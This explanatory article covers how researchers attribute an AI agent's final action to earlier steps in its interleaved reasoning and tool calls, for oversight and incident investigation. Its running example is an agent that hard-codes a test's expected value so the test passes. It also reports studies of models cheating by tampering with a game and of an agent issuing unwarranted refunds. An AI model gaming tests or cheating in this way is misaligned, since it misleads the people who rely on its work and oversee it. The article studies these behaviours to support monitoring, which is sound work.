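# Attributing an AI model's final action to its reasoning when reasoning and actions are interleaved

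## Reasoning traces, actions and the question of what caused what

An AI agent is a language model that alternates between writing out reasoning and using tools, such as a search engine or a code runner, whose results it reads before reasoning again. Eventually it takes a final action that affects someone else, such as editing a file, sending an email or issuing a refund. Attribution means assigning each earlier step a share of the responsibility for that final action. The reasoning text in the log may not match the computation that produced the action, even though it reads like a plain-English explanation. "What caused the action?" can also mean several different questions, which have different answers.

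### How a model writes, reasons and acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different text on different runs.

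Researchers can also use the probabilities to score existing text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If the three tokens of a short edit have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the edit has probability 0.36 and a log probability of about −1.02. The closer the log probability is to zero, the more likely the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of an earlier passage on a later one by removing the earlier passage and calculating how much the log probability of the later one changes.

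A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Researchers first obtained these traces by asking models to think out loud, and developers now train models to produce them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) says this training mostly rewards the final result and shapes the trace only indirectly, through its contribution to that result.

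The trace also serves as the model's working memory. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token passes through a fixed sequence of layers. Information from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back, so a long enough chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks, some of the real reasoning must appear in the trace. Other relevant reasoning can stay in the activations, the internal numbers the model computes along the way, so the trace is always an incomplete record.

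Agents alternate this reasoning with actions. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the prompting method ReAct as a representative starting point for this pattern. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of agent models, writes a run as a sequence *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂, ..., where *r* is reasoning, *a* is an action and *o* is the observation that the action returns. In this scheme, which the report calls interleaved thinking, every earlier thought remains visible to the model. Other systems do all their reasoning before the first action, or delete old thoughts at each turn.

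If old thoughts stay in the model's context, a phrase from the first turn can directly influence an edit made twenty turns later, but if the software deletes them, they can influence later steps only through the actions they led to and the results of those actions. MiniMax's developers compared the two arrangements and found consistent gains from keeping the thoughts, especially in web research and software engineering. So earlier thoughts do contribute to later behaviour on average, though an average over many tasks cannot show which thought mattered in a particular run.

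### A coding agent and a failing test

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The agent ends by hard-coding the answer, meaning it writes the expected value into the program as a constant instead of fixing the calculation. The test then passes even though the program is still wrong.

| Step | What happens | Reruns from this point that end in a hard-coded 42 (invented figures) |
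|---|---|---|
| T1 | The agent writes "run the test" and runs it | 10% |
| O1 | The result comes back: "expected 42, got 41" | 10% |
| T2 | The agent writes "perhaps an off-by-one error, or I could just return 42" and opens the file | 30% |
| O2 | The file turns out to hold long, unclear code | 85% |
| T3 | The agent writes "I will return 42 directly" | 99% |
| Final action | The agent edits the function so that it returns 42 | |

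The chance that the agent hard-codes the answer rises most at O2. If the code there had been short and clear, the agent would usually have found the off-by-one error (a count that stops one too early or too late) and fixed it. Before T3, the agent was already going to hard-code the answer in 85% of reruns, and T3 adds only 14 percentage points. Most people who had to quote the reason would still quote T3, because it states the decision explicitly.

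O1 does not change the percentage, because the test would return the same message on almost every rerun. But the agent could not have typed 42 without seeing that message, assuming the number appears nowhere else. So T3 states the action, O2 made it likely, and O1 was necessary for it.

The answer also depends on how the question is worded. "Why 42 and not some other number?" points to O1, while "why a constant and not a repair?" points to T2 and O2. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) base their whole approach on this in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. In their example, an airline's agent cancels a booking. The choice to cancel rests on company policy and the customer's confirmation, whereas the booking number comes from the customer's original request. A method that returns one "main cause" per action cannot account for both the choice and the number.

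*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows a similar split in a system simple enough to solve by hand. A retrieval step yields 0 or 1 with equal chance. A later tool call copies that value nine times in ten and flips it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values, and two other steps do nothing. Mahale applied two rules to 60 simulated runs. The first, which identifies the step where the outcome became inevitable, picked the tool call every time. The second, which identifies the step whose own action accounted for the difference, picked the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible and asks only that anyone reporting an attribution state which question it answers.

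In the same toy system, the retrieval has a direct effect, because its value enters the average, and a mediated effect, because the tool call copies it. On the runs where the tool call flips the value, these effects cancel exactly, so the retrieval's total effect is zero even though its value still enters the average. A measured effect of zero therefore does not prove that a step had no influence.

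### Necessity, sufficiency, faithfulness and monitorability

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) treats sufficiency and necessity as two dimensions of any causal relation. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause is present, and necessary to the extent that the effect does not occur when the cause is absent. In the coding run, T3 is close to sufficient, since an agent that has just written it nearly always makes the edit, but it is far from necessary. O1 is close to necessary but far from sufficient.

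For reasoning traces, *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adapts the counterfactual definitions of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. There sufficiency belongs to a whole chain of reasoning, and necessity to a single step within it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, define both for single sentences in an agent's history, using log probabilities. For a sentence *s*, a history *H* and an action *a*:

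- Drop(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *H*) − log *p*(*a* | *H* without *s*). A large value means that removing the sentence makes the action much less likely, so the sentence is necessary.
- Hold(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *s* alone) − log *p*(*a* | *H*). A value near zero or above means that the sentence by itself supports the action about as well as the full history does, so it is sufficient.

Attribution goes further than either definition because it has to turn such relations into a score for every step. Qian and colleagues add the two numbers. Any method has to make some such choice, and necessity alone would be a poor one. T2 and T3 both contain the idea of returning 42, so removing one leaves the other. Each could then look dispensable even if the action depended on having at least one of them.

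Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning represents the process that produced the action. If the agent's activations already favoured the constant before T2, and "perhaps an off-by-one error" was padding, the trace would be unfaithful. T3 could still have a high attribution score, because its words make the edit more likely once they are in the agent's context. Even a perfectly faithful trace would not show which of its steps mattered most.

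The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses a similar definition and notes that the evidence may come from actions or activations as well as from the trace. A monitor that reads "I will return 42 directly" can block the edit without determining whether T2 or O2 caused it.

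Korbak and colleagues use "necessity" in a different sense, to mean that a model cannot do a task at all without thinking out loud. They contrast this with a mere propensity to think out loud. Their term describes a whole trace and a task, not the role of one step in one action.

### What counts as a step

Any attribution must first divide the run into units. Tokens are the smallest choice, and using them gives the "42" in T3 its own score. But a single token rarely expresses a reason, and a long run contains many thousands of them. Sentences are closer to what a reader would call a thought, but T2 contains both a sensible diagnosis and a tempting shortcut, and one score for the sentence can't separate their effects. Paragraphs require fewer tests but combine more ideas under one score. A whole action with its result, such as opening the file and getting unclear code, suits an engineer who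 wants to know where in the log to look.

Researchers often mix units of different sizes. Qian and colleagues first score whole components, labelled as user input, thought, tool call, observation or memory, and then score the sentences inside the highest-scoring components. Liu and colleagues allow either a full step or a shorter span. Wei and colleagues let the user choose the units, which affects the amount of computation because the number of passes through their model grows in proportion to the number of units.

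A score summed over tokens tends to grow with the length of the passage, so long units can look important merely because they are long. Wei and colleagues average the score over the tokens of the passage they want to explain. Liu and colleagues score the earlier units and divide each unit's total by the square root of its length, so that evidence spread over many words still counts.

### Three levels at which to look for causes

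Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal question, and a result at one level does not carry over to the others.

At the level of internal activations, the question is how the model carried information from one piece of text to another, such as whether the "42" in the final edit came from its representation of O1, T2 or T3. Answering this requires access to the model's internals.

A different approach is to study the distribution of possible traces. The researcher changes or resamples a step, lets the agent continue many times, and counts the outcomes. The percentages in the table were measured this way. They include the effect of the change on everything the agent writes afterwards, but measuring them requires a lot of computation because every continuation has to be generated afresh.

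At the remaining level, which Wei and colleagues call local causality, the researcher studies one fixed trace. They keep the words of the actual run, remove one unit, and measure how the log probability of the recorded action changes. The model only scores existing text, so this takes much less compute than generating new traces. It also suits someone who wants to explain the trace in front of them rather than others the model might have produced.

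The levels can give very different results for the same step, as O1 shows. If we delete the test result but keep the rest of the trace fixed, "42" still appears in T2 and T3, so the edit stays likely and O1 looks unimportant. If we instead let the agent rewrite everything after the deletion, the number never enters the trace and the hard-coded 42 almost disappears. In Mahale's terms, O1 has a small direct effect and a large mediated one. Both calculations are correct, but a user who is given only the first would conclude that the error message hardly mattered.

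### Why people want the answer

Much of the demand for this kind of attribution comes from people whose job is to keep AI systems under control. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on that job by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations. It divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor who found the hard-coded 42 would want to know whether the messy file caused it or whether the model takes such shortcuts everywhere, because tidying the file would fix only the first problem.

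In a summary of the report, Taylor calls the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal at present and describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum that is not sufficient by itself. The report also advises developers to keep logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour, which resampling an agent's run would also require. Its central finding is that what current oversight relies on will probably weaken unless developers intervene. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published alongside the report, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. The institute's follow-up, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), measures the decline.

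Investigators often lack the reasoning trace. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought. Even having the trace does not establish why the agent acted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a real incident in which the model's written justifications were invalid.

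Some cases never become incidents. Qian and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that receives a question about a late parcel and issues a refund because of a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. The customer is pleased and no error appears in any log, so a search for failures would not find the case.

A further reason is legal. Mahale notes that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Act's logging and technical documentation duties, which could provide the evidence for such an explanation, do not apply to the high-risk systems in question until 2 December 2027.

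## Why interleaved reasoning makes attribution hard

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one event to another when the first can directly affect the second. In the graph for the coding run, an early thought can affect the final edit by many routes, and the number of routes causes several of the difficulties of attribution.

### The causal graph of the coding run

The graph has a node for the user's request, one for each of the steps T1, O1, T2, O2 and T3, and one for the final edit. If the agent keeps all its text in context, everything there can affect what the model writes next. T3 therefore has arrows from the request and all four earlier steps, and the edit has arrows from those five nodes and T3. Tool results have fewer causes. O2 depends on the file on disk and the command that opened it, not on what the agent was thinking when it gave the command.

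T2, which contains both a thought and that command, can reach the final edit in four ways:

- directly, because the words "return 42" are still in the context when the model writes the edit
- through T3, which repeats the idea
- through O2, because the command in T2 brings the unclear code into the context, and the code makes a shortcut more likely
- through O2 and then T3, because the unclear code leads the agent to write "I will return 42 directly"

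Counted the same way, T1 has twelve routes. Each additional thought in between doubles the number, so a thought with 20 others between it and the final action has more than a million routes, even without counting routes through tool results.

Computation outside the text could also lead to the edit. For example, an unwritten tendency to use a constant could produce both T3 and the edit, making T3 a by-product of the decision rather than its cause. The log would show T3 before the edit in either case.

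The choice of unit also affects the graph. In a two-week research sprint on why agents cheat at board games, Gerson and Aditya used whole actions as nodes. They couldn't tell from an action's high score whether its reasoning, its command or both had the effect.

### Overlapping causes

Thoughts in a trace often repeat each other. In this example, an investigator removes T2, T3 or both, leaves the rest of the trace unchanged and has the coding agent make its edit immediately. The figures below, again invented, give the chance that the agent hard-codes the answer in each case.

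| Thoughts left in the trace | Chance of hard-coding |
|---|---|
| T2 and T3 | 0.99 |
| T3 only | 0.98 |
| T2 only | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.35 |

Removing T2 alone lowers the chance by 0.01, and removing T3 alone lowers it by 0.24. These add up to 0.25, but removing both lowers the chance by 0.64. Either thought can supply the other 0.39 when its counterpart is absent, so a test that removes one step at a time misses it.

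Removing the thoughts one after the other does account for the whole 0.64, but the shares depend on the order. If T2 is removed first, it gets 0.01 and T3 gets 0.63. If T3 is removed first, it gets 0.24 and T2 gets 0.40. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over all the orders and gives 0.205 to T2 and 0.435 to T3. These shares also add up to 0.64, but no actual removal of T2 lowers the chance by 0.205. An exact calculation also needs the result for every combination of steps, and 30 sentences have more than a billion combinations.

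Individual scores can also add up to more than the real effect. If the edit needed both the number 42 and the plan to use a constant, and each appeared only once, removing either would bring the chance of the edit close to zero. Each would therefore score about 0.99, and the total would be nearly twice the real effect.

Interleaving tends to make the agent restate what it has learned before going on. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. A calculator returns 7500. The agent's next thought repeats that figure, and so does its thought after the database result. Deleting any one of the three copies would leave two for the final answer to draw on.

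### Ideas that come back

If the investigator lets the agent continue after a deletion, the deleted idea may return. Suppose the investigator cuts "or I could just return 42" from T2. The agent still opens the file, finds long, unclear code and may think of returning the constant at that point. If this happens often, the rate of hard-coding barely falls, and T2 looks unimportant even though it supplied the idea in the actual run. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would have produced in its absence. Resampling experiments have measured how often removed ideas reappear.

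Inserting text creates a related problem. If the investigator writes "the user has forbidden constants" into T2, the agent may check the request, see that the user said no such thing and return to its plan. The edit would then be just as likely as before, but only because the agent rejected the sentence, and a real prohibition might have prevented the edit.

A description of an event can also influence an agent less than the event itself. Gerson and Aditya had agents play a practice game of tic-tac-toe on a large board before an official game. In the official game, the agents could give up points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5 both cheated more and asked for more hints after losing the practice game than after winning it. When they were only told how a practice game had gone, the difference mostly disappeared for o3 and shrank for GPT-5. An experiment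 that replaces a run's history with a one-line account of it can therefore underestimate the history's effect.

### Influence spread over many steps

A plan may also form gradually. Suppose 40 sentences each raise the chance of a hard-coded answer by 1.5 percentage points. Together they raise it by 60 points, but each effect is too small to measure without a very large number of reruns. Gerson and Aditya used 20 reruns of o3 from each point they studied. With 20 reruns from just before a sentence and 20 from just after it, and a chance of hard-coding near one half, the measured difference has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point would take 20,000 reruns from each of the two points, for every sentence.

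They may have found such a case in a GPT-5 run that ended with the agent buying a hint. The chance of that outcome rose gradually over the run, with the largest rises at routine actions such as reading the game's code. They suggest that reasoning in favour of hints accumulated. But with so few reruns, it is hard to tell a real pattern from the effect of a few rare samples.

### Tool results from a changing world

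The investigator needs the project as it was at T2 to rerun the coding agent from that point. After the final edit, the function returns 42 and the test passes, so a rerun using the final files would start from a program that seems to need no repair. Saving a copy of the files before every step solves this for code in a sandbox, but it doesn't help when a shop's stock has changed or a customer has already read the agent's email.

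Replaying recorded tool results avoids touching external systems, but it works only as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the agent opens a different file in a rerun, the log has no result for that call. The investigator then has to make the call for real or invent a plausible result, and an invented result may lead the agent to act differently than the real one would have.

Randomness in the environment also makes it hard to separate the effect of an agent's decisions from the effect of chance. Suppose a test server times out on one call in five, and an agent always takes a shortcut after a time-out but never otherwise. Calling the server raises the chance of a shortcut from 0 to 20%, and the time-out raises it from 20% to 100%. A score that treats the call and its result as a single step attributes all 100 percentage points to the agent's decision to call the server, although 80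 of them came from the time-out.

### What the model can still see

All these examples assume that earlier thoughts stay in the context. Whether they do depends on the model, the API, and the software that calls it. A "turn" is everything an agent does between two user messages, including its tool calls. Within a turn, current APIs can carry thoughts from one tool call to the next if the software sends them back with each result. Models differ more in what happens to thoughts after the user's next message. The rules are in Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, and Google's *Thought signatures*.

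| Models | Do thoughts stay between tool calls? | Do they stay after the user's next message? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Yes | Yes, by default |
| Earlier Claude models | Yes | No, by default |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family | Yes | Yes, by default |
| OpenAI's hosted models before GPT-5.6 | Yes | No, by default |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | Yes | No, once the agent has given its final answer |
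| Google's Gemini 3 | Yes, in encrypted form; leaving them out causes an error | Only if the software sends them back, which is optional |

Developers can override some of these defaults. They can also delete old tool results to save space, as Anthropic's *Context editing* describes, which could remove O1 but leave the thoughts it prompted.

Software also loses a model's reasoning by mistake. Willison (2025) quotes MiniMax's complaint that many applications failed to send its model's earlier thinking back, mainly because a widely used OpenAI interface had no way to do so. A change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar effect on some sessions from 26 March 2026. It was supposed to clear old thinking once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing the thinking at every turn, according to the company's explanation quoted in *An update on recent Claude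 Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's engineers wrote that Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory" of why it had chosen its course.

Gerson and Aditya found that agents that kept their thoughts usually worked out once, near the start, whether a hint was worth its price, and then stuck to that conclusion. Agents that lost their thoughts had to work it out again before each action, and in many cases they came to a different conclusion or didn't reconsider the question at all. The researchers recommend keeping thoughts wherever possible, because otherwise the experimenter is hardly studying a single coherent agent.

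In the causal graph, deleting the words of T2 before the agent writes T3 leaves only two of T2's four routes to the edit. But the log may still contain T2 in full, so an investigator who gives the model the whole log and measures the effect of deleting T2 would be testing a context the agent never had. OpenAI's interface reports with each response whether the model used reasoning from earlier turns, so developers can at least record that setting.

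An agent may also write no thought at the step an investigator wants to explain. In Anthropic's revenue example, an agent without interleaved thinking reasons once, before it calls the calculator. It then queries the database and states that revenue is 44% above average without writing any more reasoning, so the investigator has no thought about the comparison to score.

### Summaries in place of thoughts

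Outside researchers often cannot read the reasoning they want to explain. Anthropic's interface never returns the raw text, only a summary written by a different model, and with recent Claude models even the summary is left out unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning and provides summaries on request. The agent, however, works from its original reasoning, which the developer's software sends back in encrypted form.

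The agent therefore never read the sentences in the summary. Deleting one would not affect the agent, so the tests that score sentences cannot be applied to it. Several recent Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching the agent. When a developer asks for summaries, these updates arrive in the same form as summarised reasoning, so an investigator could easily mistake a message to the user for private reasoning.

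Gerson and Aditya could rerun an agent from before or after a whole action, but not from the middle of a thought, and they warn that summaries of the reasoning may omit or distort it. They still found the summaries useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, one action that strongly affected whether o3 cheated came with a summary with a sentence about ideally avoiding hints to maximise its score. They propose checking whether similar sentences appear in influential actions across many runs.

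Companies have also begun to restrict a basic causal experiment, in which a researcher changes something early in a run and keeps the later thoughts as they were. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people were editing conversations to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, which they could then use to train rival models. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and for new accounts on several other models, the interface now rejects a request if anything before a thought has changed, unless the developer chooses to drop the affected thoughts. On OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, rewriting an earlier tool result removes the reasoning that follows it, but deleting a whole item does not by itself remove that reasoning.

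In the coding run, an investigator could no longer change the number in O1 while keeping T2 and T3, so they could not measure O1's direct effect. The edited request would lack both the original number and the later thoughts, and either loss could cause a change in the final action. Open-weight models have none of these restrictions, but Gerson and Aditya could produce sophisticated cheating in their games only with closed models.

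### Interpretability tools and whole trajectories

Access to a model's internals does not solve the problem either. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain behaviour from a model's weights and activations, and most of its tools examine one forward pass, a single run of the network that gives the probabilities for the next token. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens makes about 20,000 such passes, with a token sampled at random after each one and tool results added along the way. Tracing the "42" in the final edit may well show that the model copied it from T3. That would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the agent gave up on a repair.

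Activation patching is a typical example. A researcher runs a model on two nearly identical prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, then copies activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and checks which copies change the answer from Paris to Rome. The method needs two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, and it works best when a few locations inside the model carry the fact.

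In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue that an agent's trajectory, its whole sequence of steps, rarely meets these conditions. Many parts of the model and its input can share responsibility. The context changes after every action, so no two steps have a comparable baseline, and a mistake may appear several steps after the decision that caused it. The outcome also depends on the environment, which existing tools ignore. They accept that these tools can deal with a malformed command or a misremembered fact, but they are concerned about actions that look sensible in themselves and follow from a bad plan.

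One study examined web agents that invent page elements, such as a search box the page doesn't have. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, received a list of the possible actions on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Amplifying or disturbing single components of the network mostly had little effect. The best joint adjustment of several components corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Activation patching showed that the list influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list mattered.

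The researchers also had trouble making comparison runs. When they removed the agent's valid choice from the list, the agent invented an element in only 38% of cases and otherwise picked another valid action. After one step, the new run and the original were on such different pages that the researchers could no longer compare them.

One of their results fits the argument less well. They trained a probe on the activations just before the agent wrote anything, and it predicted invented actions with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along a direction found by such a probe removed up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. So there was a simple way to control this failure, although it worked much less well when the researchers changed only the format of the list. The probe result shows that the model was already more likely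 to make the mistake before it wrote the action, but not that the mistake began in an earlier step.

A single kind of error in one small model isn't enough to show how widely existing tools will work. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) review methods designed for static models and find them poorly suited to decisions that build on one another over time. To test any replacement, researchers would need agent runs in which they already know what triggered the failure. According to Aghzal and colleagues, no interpretability benchmark for agents exists yet, and its designers would first have to define what counts as a correct explanation.

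## Resampling what follows a step

A step can affect the final action through many routes. Resampling measures their combined effect, so the investigator does not have to trace each one.

### The procedure

To score a step *S*, the investigator does the following:

1. Cut the trace just before *S* and let the model continue, say, 100 times. In each rollout the model writes some step *T* where *S* used to be, then carries on to a final action.
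2. Cut the trace just after *S* and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. Discard the rollouts from step 1 in which *T* means the same as *S*.
4. Compare the outcomes of the two batches.

The importance of a step *S* is the difference between *p*(outcome | *S* kept) and *p*(outcome | *S* replaced by a step with a different meaning). The model generates the replacements, so they are on-policy, meaning text it could plausibly have written at that point. Rollouts from just after one step are also rollouts from just before the next, so a trace needs only one batch per step boundary.

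When the outcome is a simple yes or no, the investigator can subtract one probability from the other. For tasks with many possible answers, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole distributions *P* and *Q*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)], summed over all outcomes *x*

The result is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when outcomes that are likely under *P* are rare under *Q*. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a step made the actual outcome more or less likely.

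### Thought anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this procedure to single sentences in mathematical reasoning. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, and ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, and ran 100 rollouts from every sentence.

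To decide whether a replacement differed in meaning from the original sentence, they embedded both with a separate language model and computed the cosine similarity of the embeddings. They counted a pair as different if the similarity was below 0.8, the median in their data. They defined a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers with a different sentence in its place (*P*) and with the original sentence (*Q*).

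Sentences that set out a plan scored consistently higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. So did sentences that expressed doubt or backtracked, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". The researchers call the most influential sentences thought anchors. The same kinds of sentence scored highest when they repeated the experiment with a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

An older test gives a different ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it answer at once and measures how the answers change. Calculations had the largest effect under that test because a calculation may supply the answer immediately, while a plan has no effect if the model can't carry it out. Resampling lets the model carry out the plan, so the plan's measured effect includes that of the calculations that follow from it.

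In one of the problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. That is wrong, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero does not count. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, which Bogdan and Macar quote in their account of the work, the model raised the possibility of converting the number to decimal first. The chance of a correct answer then rose sharply, and the model went on to convert the number to 419,430 and get the correct answer, 19 bits. Sentence 13 contains no calculation, and the forced-answer test did not reveal its importance.

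The same rollouts can be used to measure how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence made the model 32 percentage points more likely to then decide to go through each step again. An earlier sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck by 22 points.

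These rankings come from 20 traces per model, on problems chosen because the model's answers varied. This was necessary because no sentence can change the answer to a problem that the model solves every time. But the scores therefore cover only reasoning on problems that the model solves some of the time, which may not resemble an agent's routine work.

### Advantage and changepoints

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow their measure from reinforcement learning, the training of models by reward. They give a rollout a reward of 1 if it ends in the same final answer as the original trace and 0 otherwise. The value *V* is the average reward over rollouts from just before a step, and *Q* is the average from just after it. The step's advantage is

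*A* = *Q* − *V*

A positive advantage means that the step made the actual answer more likely. KL divergence doesn't show whether the step made that answer more or less likely, and it can also rise when probability shifts among other answers.

Du and colleagues open with an example from a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model suspected an error in the problem setup and decided to check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer. At step 305, it suspected that its coordinates for point A were wrong. This led it to a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look almost equally important in the text. Du and colleagues also tested whether other models could pick out the important steps from the text.

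When the chance of reaching the final answer is near one half, comparing two neighbouring cuts with 50 rollouts each can reliably detect only jumps of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point jump would take about 392 rollouts per cut. Du and colleagues need fewer per cut because they assume that the chance stays level for a while, jumps, and stays level again. Their algorithm looks for the jumps, called changepoints, and pools all the rollouts between them. A level stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a 10-point jump.

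They call a step consequential only if it passes two more tests. The probability that the true jump exceeds 0.1 must be at least 95%, and the data must place the jump at one particular step. Of the 17,310 jumps the algorithm found, 7,563 passed. To check reliability, the researchers divided the rollouts into two equal groups and repeated the analysis on one. Between 97% and 99% of the steps selected this way also met the criterion in the other group, compared with between 10% and 36% of steps selected by comparing neighbouring cuts directly.

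The method has trouble with gradual change. In simulations where the chance rose evenly over five steps, it credited a single step 81% of the time. A pattern typical of such gradual rises appeared in 4% to 13% of real traces, most often in those of a model with its thinking mode on. The method can also credit no sentence at all, because when many sentences each contribute a little, none has an advantage above 0.1, the threshold for counting as consequential.

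Du and colleagues studied small models from the Qwen3 family, mostly on mathematics problems and mostly with thinking mode off. Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the smallest model's steps without thinking mode and about 0.5% with it. In correct answers, expressions of doubt were among the steps most often consequential, which agrees with Thought Anchors. In incorrect answers, the step that stated the final answer was consequential most often, so the wrong answer often seemed to originate in that step.

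A step with no advantage can still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly evaluates a logical expression from any starting point. The model must work out each part of the expression, but it does this so reliably that no part changes its chance of success. They also found that 61% of responses were likely to be correct from the very first step in thinking mode, compared with 24% without it. This doesn't establish their claim that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins, because every rollout from the first step still contains all the reasoning that follows. A high chance of success at the first step could mean that the model already has the answer, or that it reliably works the answer out.

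The prompt can also settle the outcome before the first step. Du and colleagues asked a model to judge 100 personal disputes, with and without a sentence giving an expert's opinion. The number of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 without the opinion to 15 with it. Resampling identifies steps that make the outcome more or less likely, so it finds few when the prompt has already fixed the answer.

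### Scoring the failing test

Suppose a different coding agent, one more inclined to take shortcuts, writes the same trace as the agent in the failing-test example. It hard-codes the answer in 30% of rollouts from before T2, 70% from after T2, 75% from after O2 and 99% from after T3. The table gives this agent's scores, calculated from all the rollouts, including those that repeat the original step.

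| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage | 95% margin of error, 100 rollouts per cut | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2: considers returning 42 and opens the file | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | ±0.13 | 0.34 |
| O2: the file holds unclear code | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | ±0.12 | 0.006 |
| T3: decides to return 42 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.24 | ±0.09 | 0.60 |

The advantages add up to 0.69, the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.99. Advantages always add up to the total change, because each step starts from the chance at which the previous one ended. Scores from deleting one step at a time may not.

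For the original agent, the same three steps had advantages of 0.20, 0.55 and 0.14. The unclear code made the greatest difference to that agent, but the shortcut-prone agent had mostly settled on a constant before it saw the code. The words are identical in both runs, so a step's importance depends on what the particular model would otherwise have done, which nobody can tell from the words alone.

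T2 has the larger advantage, but T3 has the larger KL divergence because KL divergence gives extra weight to changes near certainty. T3 reduces the chance of any other outcome by a factor of 25, from 25% to 1%. Both rankings are valid, but if a report included only the top step, that step would depend on the formula used.

Discarding rollouts that repeat the original step can change the order too. Du and colleagues derive the exact relation. Let π be the share of rollouts from before the step in which the model writes that same step again, and let *Q*′ be the average reward when it writes something else. The value before the step is a weighted average of the two cases:

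*V* = π*Q* + (1 − π)*Q*′

Subtracting this from *Q* gives *A* = (1 − π)(*Q* − *Q*′), so the effect of writing this step rather than a different one is

*Q* − *Q*′ = *A* / (1 − π)

If 40% of rollouts from before T2 contain an equivalent of T2, its score rises to 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. If 70% of those from before T3 contain an equivalent of T3, its score rises to 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.80, and T3 overtakes T2. The agent would probably have repaired the function if it had written something other than T3, but it was always likely to write T3. Advantage counts only the part of the effect that was still uncertain before the step. Du and colleagues did not test the adjusted score, because it is hard to tell whether two differently worded steps are really different.

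O1 scores zero on all these measures because every rollout gets the same error message. The investigator has to replace the message with something else to find out that the agent needed it.

### Sampling error and cost

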